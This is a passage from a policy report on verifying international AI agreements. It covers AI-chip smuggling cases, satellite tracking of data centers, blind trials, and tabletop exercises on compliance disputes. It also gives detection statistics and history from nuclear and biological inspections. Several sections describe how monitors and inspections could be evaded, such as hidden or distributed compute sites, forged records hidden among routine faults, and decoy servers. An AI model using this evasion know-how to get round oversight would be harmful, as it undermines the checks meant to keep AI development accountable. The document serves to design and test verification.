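
The other case led to an indictment in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* outlines the charges against three people linked to an American server manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers on the defendants' instructions and that most went to China. They give a figure for only part of what went to China, at least $510 million of servers within a few weeks in spring 2025.

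One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Sun's plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how many chips reached China. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from half of the $2.5 billion to all of it. A plea agreement in a much smaller case is more exact, listing 1,776 H100s, which is under 1% of the computing power on the list.

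The indictment also alleges that people with a great deal of money at stake filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's own auditors. The real servers had already gone to China. Before US Commerce Department officials came to inspect, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to remove serial number stickers, which they then attached to replicas, according to the indictment.

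An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels could have reported that everything was in order. Inspectors of AI data centers would therefore need to open some of the servers or see them running.

### What remote tracking misses

Satellites and trade records can't verify the example agreement's promise to run existing models and train no new ones. A satellite can show that a building is hot and its fans are turning, but training and inference both produce heat. Even the amount of activity is uncertain, because a data center's average power draw is typically 60% to 80% of its capacity. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a site, since cloud companies rent out computing under secret deals.

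Small sites are an important gap in this tracking. Epoch AI says that its searches may miss many data centers under 100 megawatts. A 25-megawatt site could hold 10,000 chips of the kind in the example, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in about three months. Some larger sites are also hard to measure. For example, Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

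A state could hide a data center underground or underwater, or disguise it as something else, but Baker and colleagues point out that hiding it has drawbacks. Few companies know how to build a data center underwater, and someone at one of them might reveal the project. An underground site would probably cost more and involve more people than an ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart add that governments already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction.

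A state could also spread training over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a network of tens of thousands of them. Its plan for finding such a network relies on registering nearly all chips at the start of an agreement, whistleblowers among the technicians, and inspections of suspect sites.

Chinese sites are harder to track because permits may not be online and substations, which are easy to recognize in images of American sites, are often inside plain rectangular buildings. The smuggling estimates also leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allow.

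Combining the two kinds of tracking might narrow some of these gaps. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were all running, they would need at least 500 megawatts of electricity for computing, even at Abilene's efficiency. That is about three times what Horinger has. If analysts cannot find sites in China with that much unexplained capacity, either the chips are in places they cannot see or the smuggling estimate is too high.

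### A blind trial

Nobody appears to have tested these methods blind, with analysts committing to their estimates before they see the true figures. Such a trial could begin with 20 American data centers whose operators agreed to take part. The operators would give a referee each data center's peak power, number and type of chips, and start date. Several teams would then estimate the same quantities with 80% ranges, and the referee would reveal the answers only after every team had submitted.

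If a team's ranges were realistic, about 16 of the 20 should contain the true value. A team whose ranges were so narrow that they contained the true value only 60% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of scoring 16 or more. Each team could make one set of estimates from images alone and a second with permits and company statements. Comparing the two sets would indicate how much accuracy to expect in a country that publishes neither permits nor company statements.

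The trial would also need a search task, since the hardest part is finding sites that nobody has announced. The referee could choose a region where the electricity company knows every large customer, then record how many AI data centers each team found and how many ordinary buildings it mistook for them. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots before bringing in expert red teams. In a later round, operators could try to mislead the teams by covering their cooling units or running fans on an empty building.

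A new law could supply many of the true figures needed to check estimates. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), from an American advocacy group, proposes that Congress require data centers to report their electricity use, listing training and inference separately. Estimates of chip flows would be harder to check. A chipmaker could compare them with its own sales records, but those records may end with the first buyer, which is often where smuggling begins.

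### Would this expose sensitive sites?

Maps that label a data center's substation, generators and cooling could help someone sabotage it. Operators might also worry that a trial would reveal exactly how many chips they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues for openness because frontier data centers are some of the largest construction projects in the world, and the public and policymakers have known little about their true capacity.

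Foreign intelligence agencies can already photograph these sites, so they probably learn little from a public database. It might be more useful to a small group without satellites or analysts. A blind trial need not add to that risk, because the referee could publish only the percentage errors and keep the sites' names and true figures secret.

Publishing the methods creates a different risk, because states can learn from them what to hide. Anyone who has read about Horinger knows that moving fans can reveal when a building is running. A government that ran its own trial could keep its best clues secret, but other countries would then have less reason to believe its findings.

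## Simulating compliance disputes and challenge inspections

A satellite image of an unexplained building or a failed check on a network tap does not settle whether a state has broken an agreement, so officials have to decide whether to accuse it, how long to wait for an answer, and what to do if the answer is unconvincing. They can rehearse these decisions in a tabletop exercise, which needs no data center or instruments.

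The players, who may be serving officials, retired diplomats, engineers or students, take the parts of governments, inspectors or companies. A facilitator describes a situation, the teams decide what to do, and the facilitator adds new developments, such as a leak to the press. Afterwards the players discuss why they acted as they did. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, suggests that rival states could hold such exercises in unofficial talks to better understand each other's intentions and emergency procedures.

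A technical trial can measure how often a monitor raises a false alarm, but not how many alarms a government will tolerate before it accuses someone. An article in War on the Rocks describes the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, in which the two sides disagreed about the number of inspections. Each side's number reflected how much uncertainty its government was willing to accept, and did not come from seismologists. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

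Players also come under pressure from their own side. In April 2026 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation ran a mock treaty negotiation for students. The American team learned that Congress would expect strict verification and American companies would want protection from foreign inspectors. Several participants thought they could have reached agreement fairly easily without having to answer to their home governments.

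### Exercises about AI

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a tabletop exercise about a compliance dispute under an AI treaty. In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* listed red-team exercises and the handling of such disputes as subjects for future research. Most AI exercises since then have been about crises.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise held in Washington on April 8, 2025, alongside a university symposium on emerging technologies. Its scenarios concerned AI risks and the future of conflict. The United Nations' computing center held another exercise in Geneva on May 6, 2026, for technology and cybersecurity staff from international organizations (UNICC, 2026). Participants had to manage a cyber crisis that also involved misinformation and legal problems. Neither exercise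 was about whether a state had broken an agreement.

Two games come closer. In Intelligence Rising, players represent states, chiefly the United States and China, and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu, racing to build more powerful systems. In one version of the AI Futures tabletop exercise, a worried and competent American government leads an international pause. The humans won easily in one run of that version, but the AIs won easily when the designers made China the worried and competent government instead. Two runs prove little, but the contrast shows how much an outcome can depend on the roles the designers write.

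Arms control researchers have already played out disputes under fictional treaties. ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), the announcement of a session in Geneva that July, overlooks this work when it argues that no method exists for testing AI treaties and policies under realistic conditions. It does seem right that people routinely write them without such testing.

### What role-played warhead inspections found

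The student exercises that grew out of the British–Norwegian program are the most systematic example. According to Brunts's (2020) review of a book about them, inspectors visited a fictional dismantlement site where the chain of custody had been broken. The two teams discussed what might have caused the break and negotiated over whether the inspectors could accept the explanation. A failed fingerprint check at a data center would lead to much the same discussion.

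The organizers tried to separate the inspectors' confidence from their trust in the hosts. They controlled the technical information that players received and tracked its effects through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and feedback during play. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) draws on six of the simulations, with participants from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. The data were qualitative, so they are better evidence that trust affected the players' judgments than of how much it affected them.

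Bowen and Elbahtimy, with two colleagues at King's College London, published the full study in 2018. According to Brunts, they concluded that trust played a "subtle but powerful role" and filled the gaps where inspectors could not observe anything. They also cautioned that the subject needed more research, especially where the two sides are adversaries or one may be lying. An AI agreement between rivals would be such a case.

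Norway and the United Kingdom report that inspectors in their exercises gained confidence when they kept track of the weapon, understood the site's routines and had helpful hosts. They lost confidence when the hosts' information was ambiguous or inconsistent. Consistency is useful evidence because a lying host may find it hard to maintain. Helpfulness is much weaker evidence, since a guilty host can be helpful too.

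A British–American exercise in 2010 and 2011 shows that a dispute can start even between allies, without any suspected violation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* summarizes a Los Alamos paper about the exercise. The inspectors expected to check the equipment without explaining their reasons. The hosts expected an equal say, because a careless check could make an honest country appear to be cheating. The inspectors found the hosts' questions controlling and brushed them off, and the hosts began to doubt that the inspectors wanted to cooperate. A written rule about who checks the equipment might have prevented the dispute.

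The NuDiVe exercise of 2022 had many such rules. The organizers' *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes procedures that listed possible incidents and the agreed response to each. A host computed a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each batch of photographs and camera footage while the inspectors watched, and the inspectors passed it to their office by voice. Anyone could later check whether the files had changed. To keep the atmosphere professional, the organizers put the two teams in different hotels and seated them at separate tables for lunch.

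### A dispute under MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains the most detailed rules available for a similar exercise on AI. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, makes the main decisions. A technical body under the Council does the monitoring and passes everything it learns to both governments.

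Suppose that one of the two, the host, has a sensitive data center where foreign inspectors have limited access and a network tap sends out fingerprints of the traffic. During a routine check, the host's stored copy of some traffic does not produce the recorded fingerprint. The other government, the accuser, suspects that the host has replaced the evidence of a secret training run. The dispute might then develop as follows:

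| Day | What happens | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The accuser notifies the host, the Council and the head of the technical body | Either government may raise a concern |
| 1 | The host acknowledges the complaint | It has 36 hours to do so |
| 5 | The host says that a storage drive failed and damaged the recording | It has five days to clarify |
| 5 | The accuser asks for a challenge inspection | Both Council members must approve, with no deadline |
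| 6 | The host approves, and foreign officials begin searching people and vehicles leaving the site | The host must give access within 24 hours of approval |
| 7 | Inspectors enter, but the host won't hand over the drive, which it says contains military data | The inspection clause has no procedure for partial access |
| 8 | The accuser asks the Council to find a violation | Both members must agree |

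The host could have stopped this process on day 5, because the accused government can veto its own inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection. Under that rule, a host on a council of two could not block one alone. MIRI's researchers argue that their arrangement reflects the power of the two countries, and both might refuse to sign without a veto. Players could play the same dispute under both rules to see how much the veto matters.

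The timetable is fast for diplomacy (the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification), but a host could still finish an illegal training run while the accuser was waiting for an explanation. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, and 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would pass that limit in under three days. The dispute clause does not automatically require the host to stop the chips or preserve evidence during the wait. An exercise could show whether players would accept that requirement.

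By day 8 the accuser has few good options. The technical body can order chips switched off if it cannot verify their use, but the host can veto that order as well. The accuser could impose sanctions, trade restrictions or visa bans, which a government is normally expected to try under the draft before anything more drastic. It could leave the treaty, but would have to give a year's notice and either surrender its own large chip clusters or permanently disable them. It could also take "protective actions", the draft's term for measures ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes. These require credible evidence and are meant as a last resort, but a government can begin them without the Council's approval. The Council reviews them afterwards, but the government that acted can veto any finding against itself.

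The drafters hope that quick rulings will persuade governments to wait, and note that no treaty can stop a state from acting if it feels threatened. But the host can veto further inspections and any finding against itself, so the accuser might have to decide whether to impose sanctions or use force without knowing whether anyone had cheated. An exercise with experienced officials could show whether they would consider sabotage over one unexplained drive, or would accept a compromise such as examining it together.

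### When a fault looks like cheating

A fingerprint mismatch does not show what caused it. Changing one bit of a file produces a completely different hash, just as replacing the whole file would. Cankaya's working paper for MIRI calls this the attribution problem and cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction to illustrate the danger of escalating on ambiguous evidence.

Damaged records could cause many innocent mismatches. Suppose a site checks 3,000 records a day and one honest record in 100,000 is damaged. The site would have about 11 innocent mismatches a year, and a country with 100 such sites would have about 1,100. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so the parties would have to resolve nearly all mismatches in other ways.

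The proposed answer is a series of agreed steps of disclosure, but MIRI's working paper doesn't specify the steps and asks readers with experience of nuclear, chemical or biological verification to suggest a procedure. One possibility, which players could try out, is:

| Step | What the host reveals | What the accuser could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check on independent computers | Nothing new | Whether the checking equipment made a mistake |
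| Check more records from the same period | Only whether each one matches | Whether the mismatch is isolated |
| Examine maintenance logs | Some details of the site's equipment | Whether staff recorded the fault before the complaint |
| Test the failed part in a sealed room | Potentially secret data, unless an information barrier protects it | Whether the part really failed |
| Inspect the racks | The site's layout and hardware | Whether someone has altered the equipment |

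The second step takes little effort and could settle many cases. Suppose the accuser initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the host is forging one record in 10,000, and a 99% chance that there are only ordinary faults. One mismatch in 3,000 checks raises the chance of forgery to about 8%. If another 30,000 checks find no mismatches, it falls to about 0.4%, but if they find three more, it rises to about 85%. The host can't hide earlier forgeries by stopping, because the verifier already holds the fingerprints from that period.

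This calculation assumes that faults occur independently. A failed drive could damage thousands of records at once, so the host would have an innocent explanation for a cluster of mismatches, and the accuser would still need to see the drive. Before any dispute, the two sides should agree on how to examine a part that holds secrets. It would also help if the host committed to its maintenance logs every day, so that it could not invent a fault afterwards.

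They could also limit the number of unexplained faults. If a site normally has 11 a year, chance alone would produce 20 or more in less than 1% of years, so the 20th fault in a year could automatically trigger an inspection. But a host with unusually reliable equipment could then hide several forged records a year among the allowed faults.

Governments might settle some cases before anyone makes a formal complaint. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note that before the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, which ended without a formal AI agreement, American officials announced plans for an AI incident line. Organisers could include a similar line in an exercise to test whether players use it to ask about a mismatch before making an accusation.

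### How much role-play can show

Players know that no real war or company depends on their choices. An official who accepts a vague explanation in a game might reject it in a real dispute, with a president and a hostile press watching, or might be more cautious if the alternative were a real attack. Because the stakes are invented, an exercise is better for finding gaps in the rules than for predicting what governments will do. The missing procedure for partial access, for example, is a gap no matter how the players behave.

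The choice of players also affects the result. Yanikömer's *Irreversibility and Compliance in Regional Nuclear Disarmament* describes a tabletop exercise held on April 10–11, 2025. Experts designed a verification body for three fictional nuclear-armed states, then tested it under political tension and technical uncertainty. Because everyone represented a nuclear-armed state, their proposals leaned toward limited oversight. Players representing countries without nuclear weapons might have asked for more intrusive checks. An AI exercise with only American and Chinese roles could have the same bias.

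Some problems appear only when people handle real equipment. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* reports that Hoibraten, who led a team of inspectors in the NuDiVe exercise, said its lessons could not have been learned behind a desk. Working with the instruments had revealed unexpected difficulties, such as managing time. A tabletop exercise can miss such difficulties because the facilitator simply announces that the inspectors have tested the drive.

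Most exercises are run only once or a few times because the participants are busy. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) used language models to simulate an exercise about responding to an AI incident in under a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small group of people. At that speed, a thousand games would take less than 17 hours. These games could help designers find confusing rules before people play, but they would reflect a model's predictions of how officials behave, and repeating them would not correct errors in those predictions.

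A better use of human players would be to give 20 groups the same mismatch. A drive has really failed in half the games and the host is cheating in the other half, but only the control team and the host players know which. If the groups were only guessing, there would be about a 2% chance that 15 or more reached the right verdict, so a score that high would be fairly good evidence that the agreed steps help people tell a fault from a violation.

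## What a trial should measure to show that a method is ready

A score such as 15 right verdicts out of 20 is more useful to a government than a report that an exercise went well, because officials can judge whether the score is good enough. Nuclear inspectors needed such numbers too. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but defines neither term. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) describes how a group of expert advisers worked for several years and in 1977 proposed figures for how much material matters, how soon inspectors should notice its loss, how likely they should be to notice, and how often they may raise a false alarm.

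### Defining the violation and the deadline

The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity. AI has no agreed equivalent, and in its working paper MIRI asks readers how large a secret operation would have to be to matter. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips used for several months. The two states in the example might choose a 90-day training run on 10,000 chips as their threshold.

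A detection rate measured on a run of that size is weak evidence of how often the method would catch a smaller one. For hidden sites, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single analysis showing that outsiders can detect a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they likewise caution that it doesn't establish the smallest facility outsiders could find. A trial should therefore stage violations of several sizes. The IAEA similarly distinguishes containers missing most of their material from those missing some or only a little. Hidden training could take up all of a rack's time in some tests, 10% in others and 1% in the rest, with a separate detection rate measured for each.

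The deadline for detecting a violation depends on how quickly the cheater can benefit from it. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, yet its goal was to detect a diversion within a month. Cochran objects that this is too slow, and that even an alarm within ten days would leave no time for diplomacy.

Suppose a weekly check has a 10% chance of detecting the 90-day training run. Twelve checks before the run ends give a 72% chance of detecting it. If the other state needs a month to respond, only about eight of the checks come early enough, and the chance falls to 57%. A trial should record the time from the start of each violation to the alarm, and count late alarms as misses.

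The deadline for detecting cheating can also get shorter over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the later the rival starts cheating, the faster it can catch up. Under the paper's illustrative assumptions, catching up takes 12 months if the cheating starts when the pause does, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. A method that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow after a year.

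### How little a few successes prove

Suppose a red team tries to cheat 30 times and the verifier catches every attempt. The true detection probability could still be well below 100%. If it were 90%, the verifier would catch all 30 about 4% of the time, which is unlikely but possible. The usual convention is to find the probability L at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

L^n = 0.05, so L = 0.05^(1/n),

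where n is the number of attempts. For 30 attempts, L is about 90%. Statisticians call this the 95% lower confidence bound.

| Attempts, all caught | Lower bound on detection probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One miss in 30 lowers the bound to 85%. For comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives about 90% as the detection target in IAEA modeling of significant diversions.

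The bound applies only to attempts like those in the trial. If the red team used six tricks five times each, the bound for any one trick is only 55%, and a real cheat would choose the trick most likely to succeed or invent a new one. Trial reports should therefore include results for each trick. They should also include the red team's size, working time and access, because a perfect score against two students with a week to prepare is much less reassuring than the same score against an intelligence agency.

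Inspectors have to select a falsified item and then recognize that it is false, as with the altered racks in a mock inspection. The chance of selecting one can be calculated from the sample size, as long as the host can't interfere, so the staged attempts can concentrate on testing recognition.

### When false alarms swamp the inspectors

MIRI expects an AI verification system to screen millions of workloads a day. Suppose it screens one million a day and wrongly flags one permitted workload in 1,000. Inspectors would face about 1,000 false alarms a day. If the host also ran ten forbidden workloads a day and the system flagged nine of them, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. At two hours per alarm, investigating them all would take about 250 inspectors working full time.

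Before it runs a statistical test, the IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability at a small value such as 1%. That may be reasonable for tests that people follow up one at a time, but a system that ran a million checks a day would raise 10,000 false alarms a day. To raise only one a week, it could wrongly flag only one honest workload in 7 million.

A low false-alarm rate is easier to demonstrate than a high detection probability, because ordinary operation supplies a huge number of honest workloads. If n checks of honest workloads raise no alarm, the false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The system would therefore need 21 million checks without an alarm, or three weeks of operation. The host must actually be honest during those weeks, and the workloads must include everything the site normally does.

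Pooling weak evidence also helps. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, reran honest answers from four models and found at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of the answers, depending on the model. A rule that raised an alarm at the first highly suspicious token falsely flagged at least 98% of honest sequences of 250 answers.

Their alternative keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises after mismatches that normal rounding differences rarely cause, and falls when such mismatches are absent. On honest work it doesn't rise on average, so the chance of it ever reaching 200, the alarm threshold, is at most 1 in 200. With an allowance for calibration errors, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long monitoring continues. None of the honest test sequences triggered an alarm.

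With false alarms limited to 1%, the method failed to detect some slow leaks within 250 answers. The limit applies to each monitored stream of answers, so a site that monitored 10,000 servers separately might still have up to 100 false alarms. It holds only while the model, software and mix of questions remain like those used for calibration.

### Secrets, costs and conflicting readings

The host needs its own measurements of how much secret information inspectors could learn. Field Test 34 counted the classified items that inspectors could have learned, and an AI trial could do the same. The host would plant invented secrets, and a second red team, working for the verifier, would try to recover them.

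The trial can measure how many bits an instrument leaks. If each deliberate fault leaks one bit, a rigged device that causes ten faults a day would leak 3,650 bits a year. That is far too few to steal a model's weights but enough for 14 encryption keys of 256 bits each, so the acceptable rate depends on which secrets the device can access.

A trial should measure the price of the equipment, any slowdown in the host's work, and the inspectors' time. The IAEA counts time in person-days, with one person-day covering up to eight hours at a site for one inspector. Its standard agreement limits routine inspections at a reactor to 50 person-days a year. The 250 inspectors in the false-alarm example would use five times that yearly limit in a single day.

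A trial should count installation errors separately, because even a tap that works perfectly detects nothing if it is on the wrong cable. If technicians install 10,000 taps and get 1% wrong, 100 links go unmonitored, and the host may know which ones. A control team could deliberately miswire a few devices, count how many the inspectors find, and also record any unplanned mistakes.

Where both sides measure the same thing, a trial should compare their readings. Suppose the host's power meter shows 100 megawatts and the verifier's shows 96. If each meter has a typical random error of 1 megawatt (its standard deviation), chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 200 comparisons, or about once every nine days with hourly readings. But a 4-megawatt gap that persists all week suggests that someone has miscalibrated or altered a meter. The IAEA estimates the normal size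 of such differences from past pairs of readings by operators and inspectors, and a trial can start building a similar record for AI.

### Who sets the test

In a blind scenario, a control team decides when cheating will happen and keeps the schedule from the people operating the monitor, as the organizers of the test-ban exercise in Jordan did with their hidden explosion. The schedule must include days without cheating, because otherwise a monitor that always raises an alarm would get a perfect detection score. The control team could publish a cryptographic commitment to the schedule beforehand, so that nobody can change the schedule afterwards.

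Someone other than the builder should write the test plan, because builders tend to test the weaknesses they have already thought of and fixed. Lucid Computing's testbed follows this rule, and the company has also published acceptance targets in advance. Almost any monitor can look good if its builder chooses the alarm threshold after seeing the results. Setting targets beforehand also forces the two sides to discuss what they would accept before either has a result to defend.

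Publishing failures prevents another kind of selection, in which a company reports only its best trial. A method that detects 80% of attempts has about an 11% chance of catching all ten in a ten-attempt trial. If a company ran seven of these trials, it would have a 55% chance of getting at least one perfect score. The organizers can delay publishing the details of a weakness until someone has fixed it, but they should register every trial before it starts and report its score.

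Researchers still lack common tests for comparing methods. The program for the May 2026 *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists as an open question which benchmarks, red-team frameworks and datasets the field needs. A shared set of recordings from honest and dishonest workloads would be a useful start. Developers would soon tune their methods to it, so trial organizers would have to keep some recordings secret.

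### Stages from bench test to adversarial test

NASA rates new technology on a nine-level scale of readiness, from basic principles to equipment proven on a real mission. The scale needs some changes for verification, because a spacecraft's environment doesn't try to deceive it. One possible version has six stages:

| Stage | Conditions | Trials at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bench test | Parts of the method work in a laboratory on known inputs | Amodo's memory wipes, Kimpson's power monitor, the British–Norwegian plutonium detector |
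| 2. Rehearsal | People follow the procedure using surrogates or invented facts | The Torland and NuDiVe exercises, tabletop disputes |
| 3. Working pilot | The method runs on real objects or sites with a cooperative host | The Joint Verification Experiment, British practice inspections, model tests before release |
| 4. Blind trial | A control team mixes honest and dishonest cases and scores the results | Field Test 34, the Jordan exercise (one case) |
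| 5. Attacked pilot | An independent red team tries to defeat the whole system on working equipment | Lucid's testbed, once the attacks begin |
| 6. Adversarial test at scale | Specialists from both sides attack a large site often enough to test the agreed limits | None |

Amodo's inference pilot will reach stage 3 when it runs on working servers. Satellite tracking of data centers is already at stage 3, since analysts use it on real sites. A blind trial would take it to stage 4. A mock inspection of an AI data center could start at stage 2 in an empty hall, or go straight to stage 4 if a control team altered some racks at a working site. Field Test 34 partly reached stage 5, because laboratory staff falsified measurements.

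The term "attacked pilot" comes from Lucid, which describes such a pilot as only one step in a series. If a method survived an attack on two servers, a larger version would be worth designing, but installation errors and false alarms might still make it unworkable.

A rating should apply to one method, one claim and one kind of hardware. A network tap that has reached stage 5 for detecting training may be at stage 1 for identifying a particular model, and a new generation of chips could lower the tap's rating by a stage or two. When a system combines several parts, the least tested essential part should determine its rating. Researchers could also use the ratings to check forecasts of development times, such as Scher and Thiergart's.

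### How much detection is enough?

A state that cares only about its own gain will comply if cheating is worth less to it on average. Gan's model makes this precise. Let C be the value of complying, T the value of cheating successfully and R the value of being caught, after which the other state also abandons the pause and both race. If p is the probability of detection in time for the other state to respond, cheating is worth pR + (1 − p)T on average. This is no better than complying when

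p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

Gan's illustrative values are 2.5 for C, 3.2 for T and 1.0 for R, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The threshold is this low because, compared with complying, a cheat would gain only 0.7 by succeeding and lose 1.5 by getting caught. If a cheat committed five violations, each with an independent 32% chance of detection, the verifier would have an 85% chance of catching at least one.

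The argument is much weaker when one success is decisive, because a cheat that succeeds the first time doesn't have to risk a second attempt. The table holds C and R constant and raises the value of success. Its last column shows how large a trial would have to be, using the formula for a perfect score.

| Value of successful cheating (T) | Detection probability needed | Attempts a trial must catch without a miss |
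|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 32% | 3 |
| 10 | 83% | 17 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 197 |

A trial with 30 attempts could therefore be more than enough for one agreement and far too small for another. Nobody can measure T in a trial, and the two governments may disagree widely about it. T depends partly on what a temporary lead is worth. In one of Gan's simulations, the rival cheats and overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes work on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. The cheating would decide the outcome only if the rival could exploit its lead before then.

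The state that complies may also want a higher chance of detection than deterrence requires. At a detection probability of 32%, a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 5% at the start of the pause would take about eight times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, the countries would pay for at most 1.7 times the level needed for deterrence, because above that level monitoring would cost them more than they gain from the agreement. Even at that maximum, about half of all attempts would succeed. As the deadline shortens, deterrence becomes more expensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the countries are willing to pay.

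All these figures assume that the other state acts on a timely alarm. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. If a cheat expected the other state to respond to only half of the alarms, the detection probability needed in Gan's example would double to 64%. With T at 10, even a perfect detector would not deter the cheat.

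## Why success in a cooperative trial may not carry over

The detection probability in such calculations has to come from trials, and nearly every trial so far has had a host who agreed to take part. A willing host gives inspectors access on the agreed day, keeps truthful records and doesn't tamper with the monitoring equipment. A cheating state would withhold or fake this cooperation, so a detection rate measured with a willing host probably overstates the rate against an unwilling one.

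This objection is much weaker when a trial measures false alarms, the length of visits or the secrets that visits expose. Inspectors under a real treaty would also spend most of their time with compliant hosts, so a trial at an honest site should be a fair guide to all three.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT as a country without nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections. Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, explains in *Timeline IRAQ* (2004) that the inspectors' job was to check the material and installations Iraq had declared, and that governments assumed a country that had signed the treaty would keep its promise. Inspectors failed for a decade to detect Iraq's secret weapons program.

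Part of Iraq's program was at Tuwaitha, a research center that the inspectors visited regularly. They had access to four locations at the site, according to an interview with Baute in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, and most of the buildings were not on their list. They came twice a year, in April and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work between visits. The Washington Institute notes that Iraq was outwardly in full compliance. The inspectors may well have measured the declared material correctly, but they learned nothing from this about the rest of the country.

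Iraq's attempts to buy centrifuge technology abroad left traces. Iraq was much better at hiding electromagnetic separation, its other method of enriching uranium, because it built nearly everything itself. The United States had abandoned that method soon after the Second World War, and *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* notes that the details had been public for years. According to the IAEA, when inspectors arrived after the 1991 Gulf War, one of their first aims was to find the suspected centrifuges. An AI red team could make a similar mistake if it tried only the latest training methods and ignored an old, wasteful one that a state was willing to pay for.

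The weapons inspector David Kay estimated that 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers took part in Iraq's nuclear program. If each had independently had even a 0.1% chance of exposing it, the secret would almost certainly have come out. Many probably didn't know what they were working on, and those who did had good reason to fear the government. Estimates of how soon someone would reveal a secret training run need to allow for this kind of ignorance and fear.

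The ceasefire resolution of April 1991 let inspectors go anywhere at any time, interview anyone and demand any document. Baute calls these "dream conditions" and thinks no treaty would ever grant them. Iraq still denied the purpose of its weapons design center until the summer of 1995, but by then inspectors had uncovered most of the program, partly by wiping surfaces and analyzing the particles they picked up. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived the program, and Baute wrote in 2004 that later searches had not contradicted this. The agency therefore did far better against the same uncooperative government once it could look beyond the declared sites.

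*Strengthening IAEA Safeguards* says that outsiders had suspected the Iraqi program but grossly underestimated it. The shock helped produce the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires states that accept it to declare more and open more places to inspectors. Baute stresses that this still falls well short of access anywhere at any time. A government can also refuse an inspection, as North Korea did in 1993 when the IAEA wanted to investigate discrepancies in the country's declaration.

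### The visits to Soviet and Russian biological sites

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without any provision for routine inspections. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and described a large secret weapons program. Under American and British pressure, Mikhail Gorbachev invited the two countries to visit sites run by Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organization where Pasechnik had worked. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in all the visits, gives a detailed account in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

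Before the first visits in January 1991, the two sides negotiated over the choice of sites, the length of each visit, the size of the team and vaccinations. The negotiations gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that suspicious milling machines were for grinding salt.

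In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to allow visits to non-military sites at any time, with visits to military sites to follow. The visitors could choose four Russian sites in the first round, which led to an argument about what counted as one site. Two of the plants they chose shared their grounds with other suspect organizations. The Russians would open a neighboring facility only if the visitors gave up one of their other choices.

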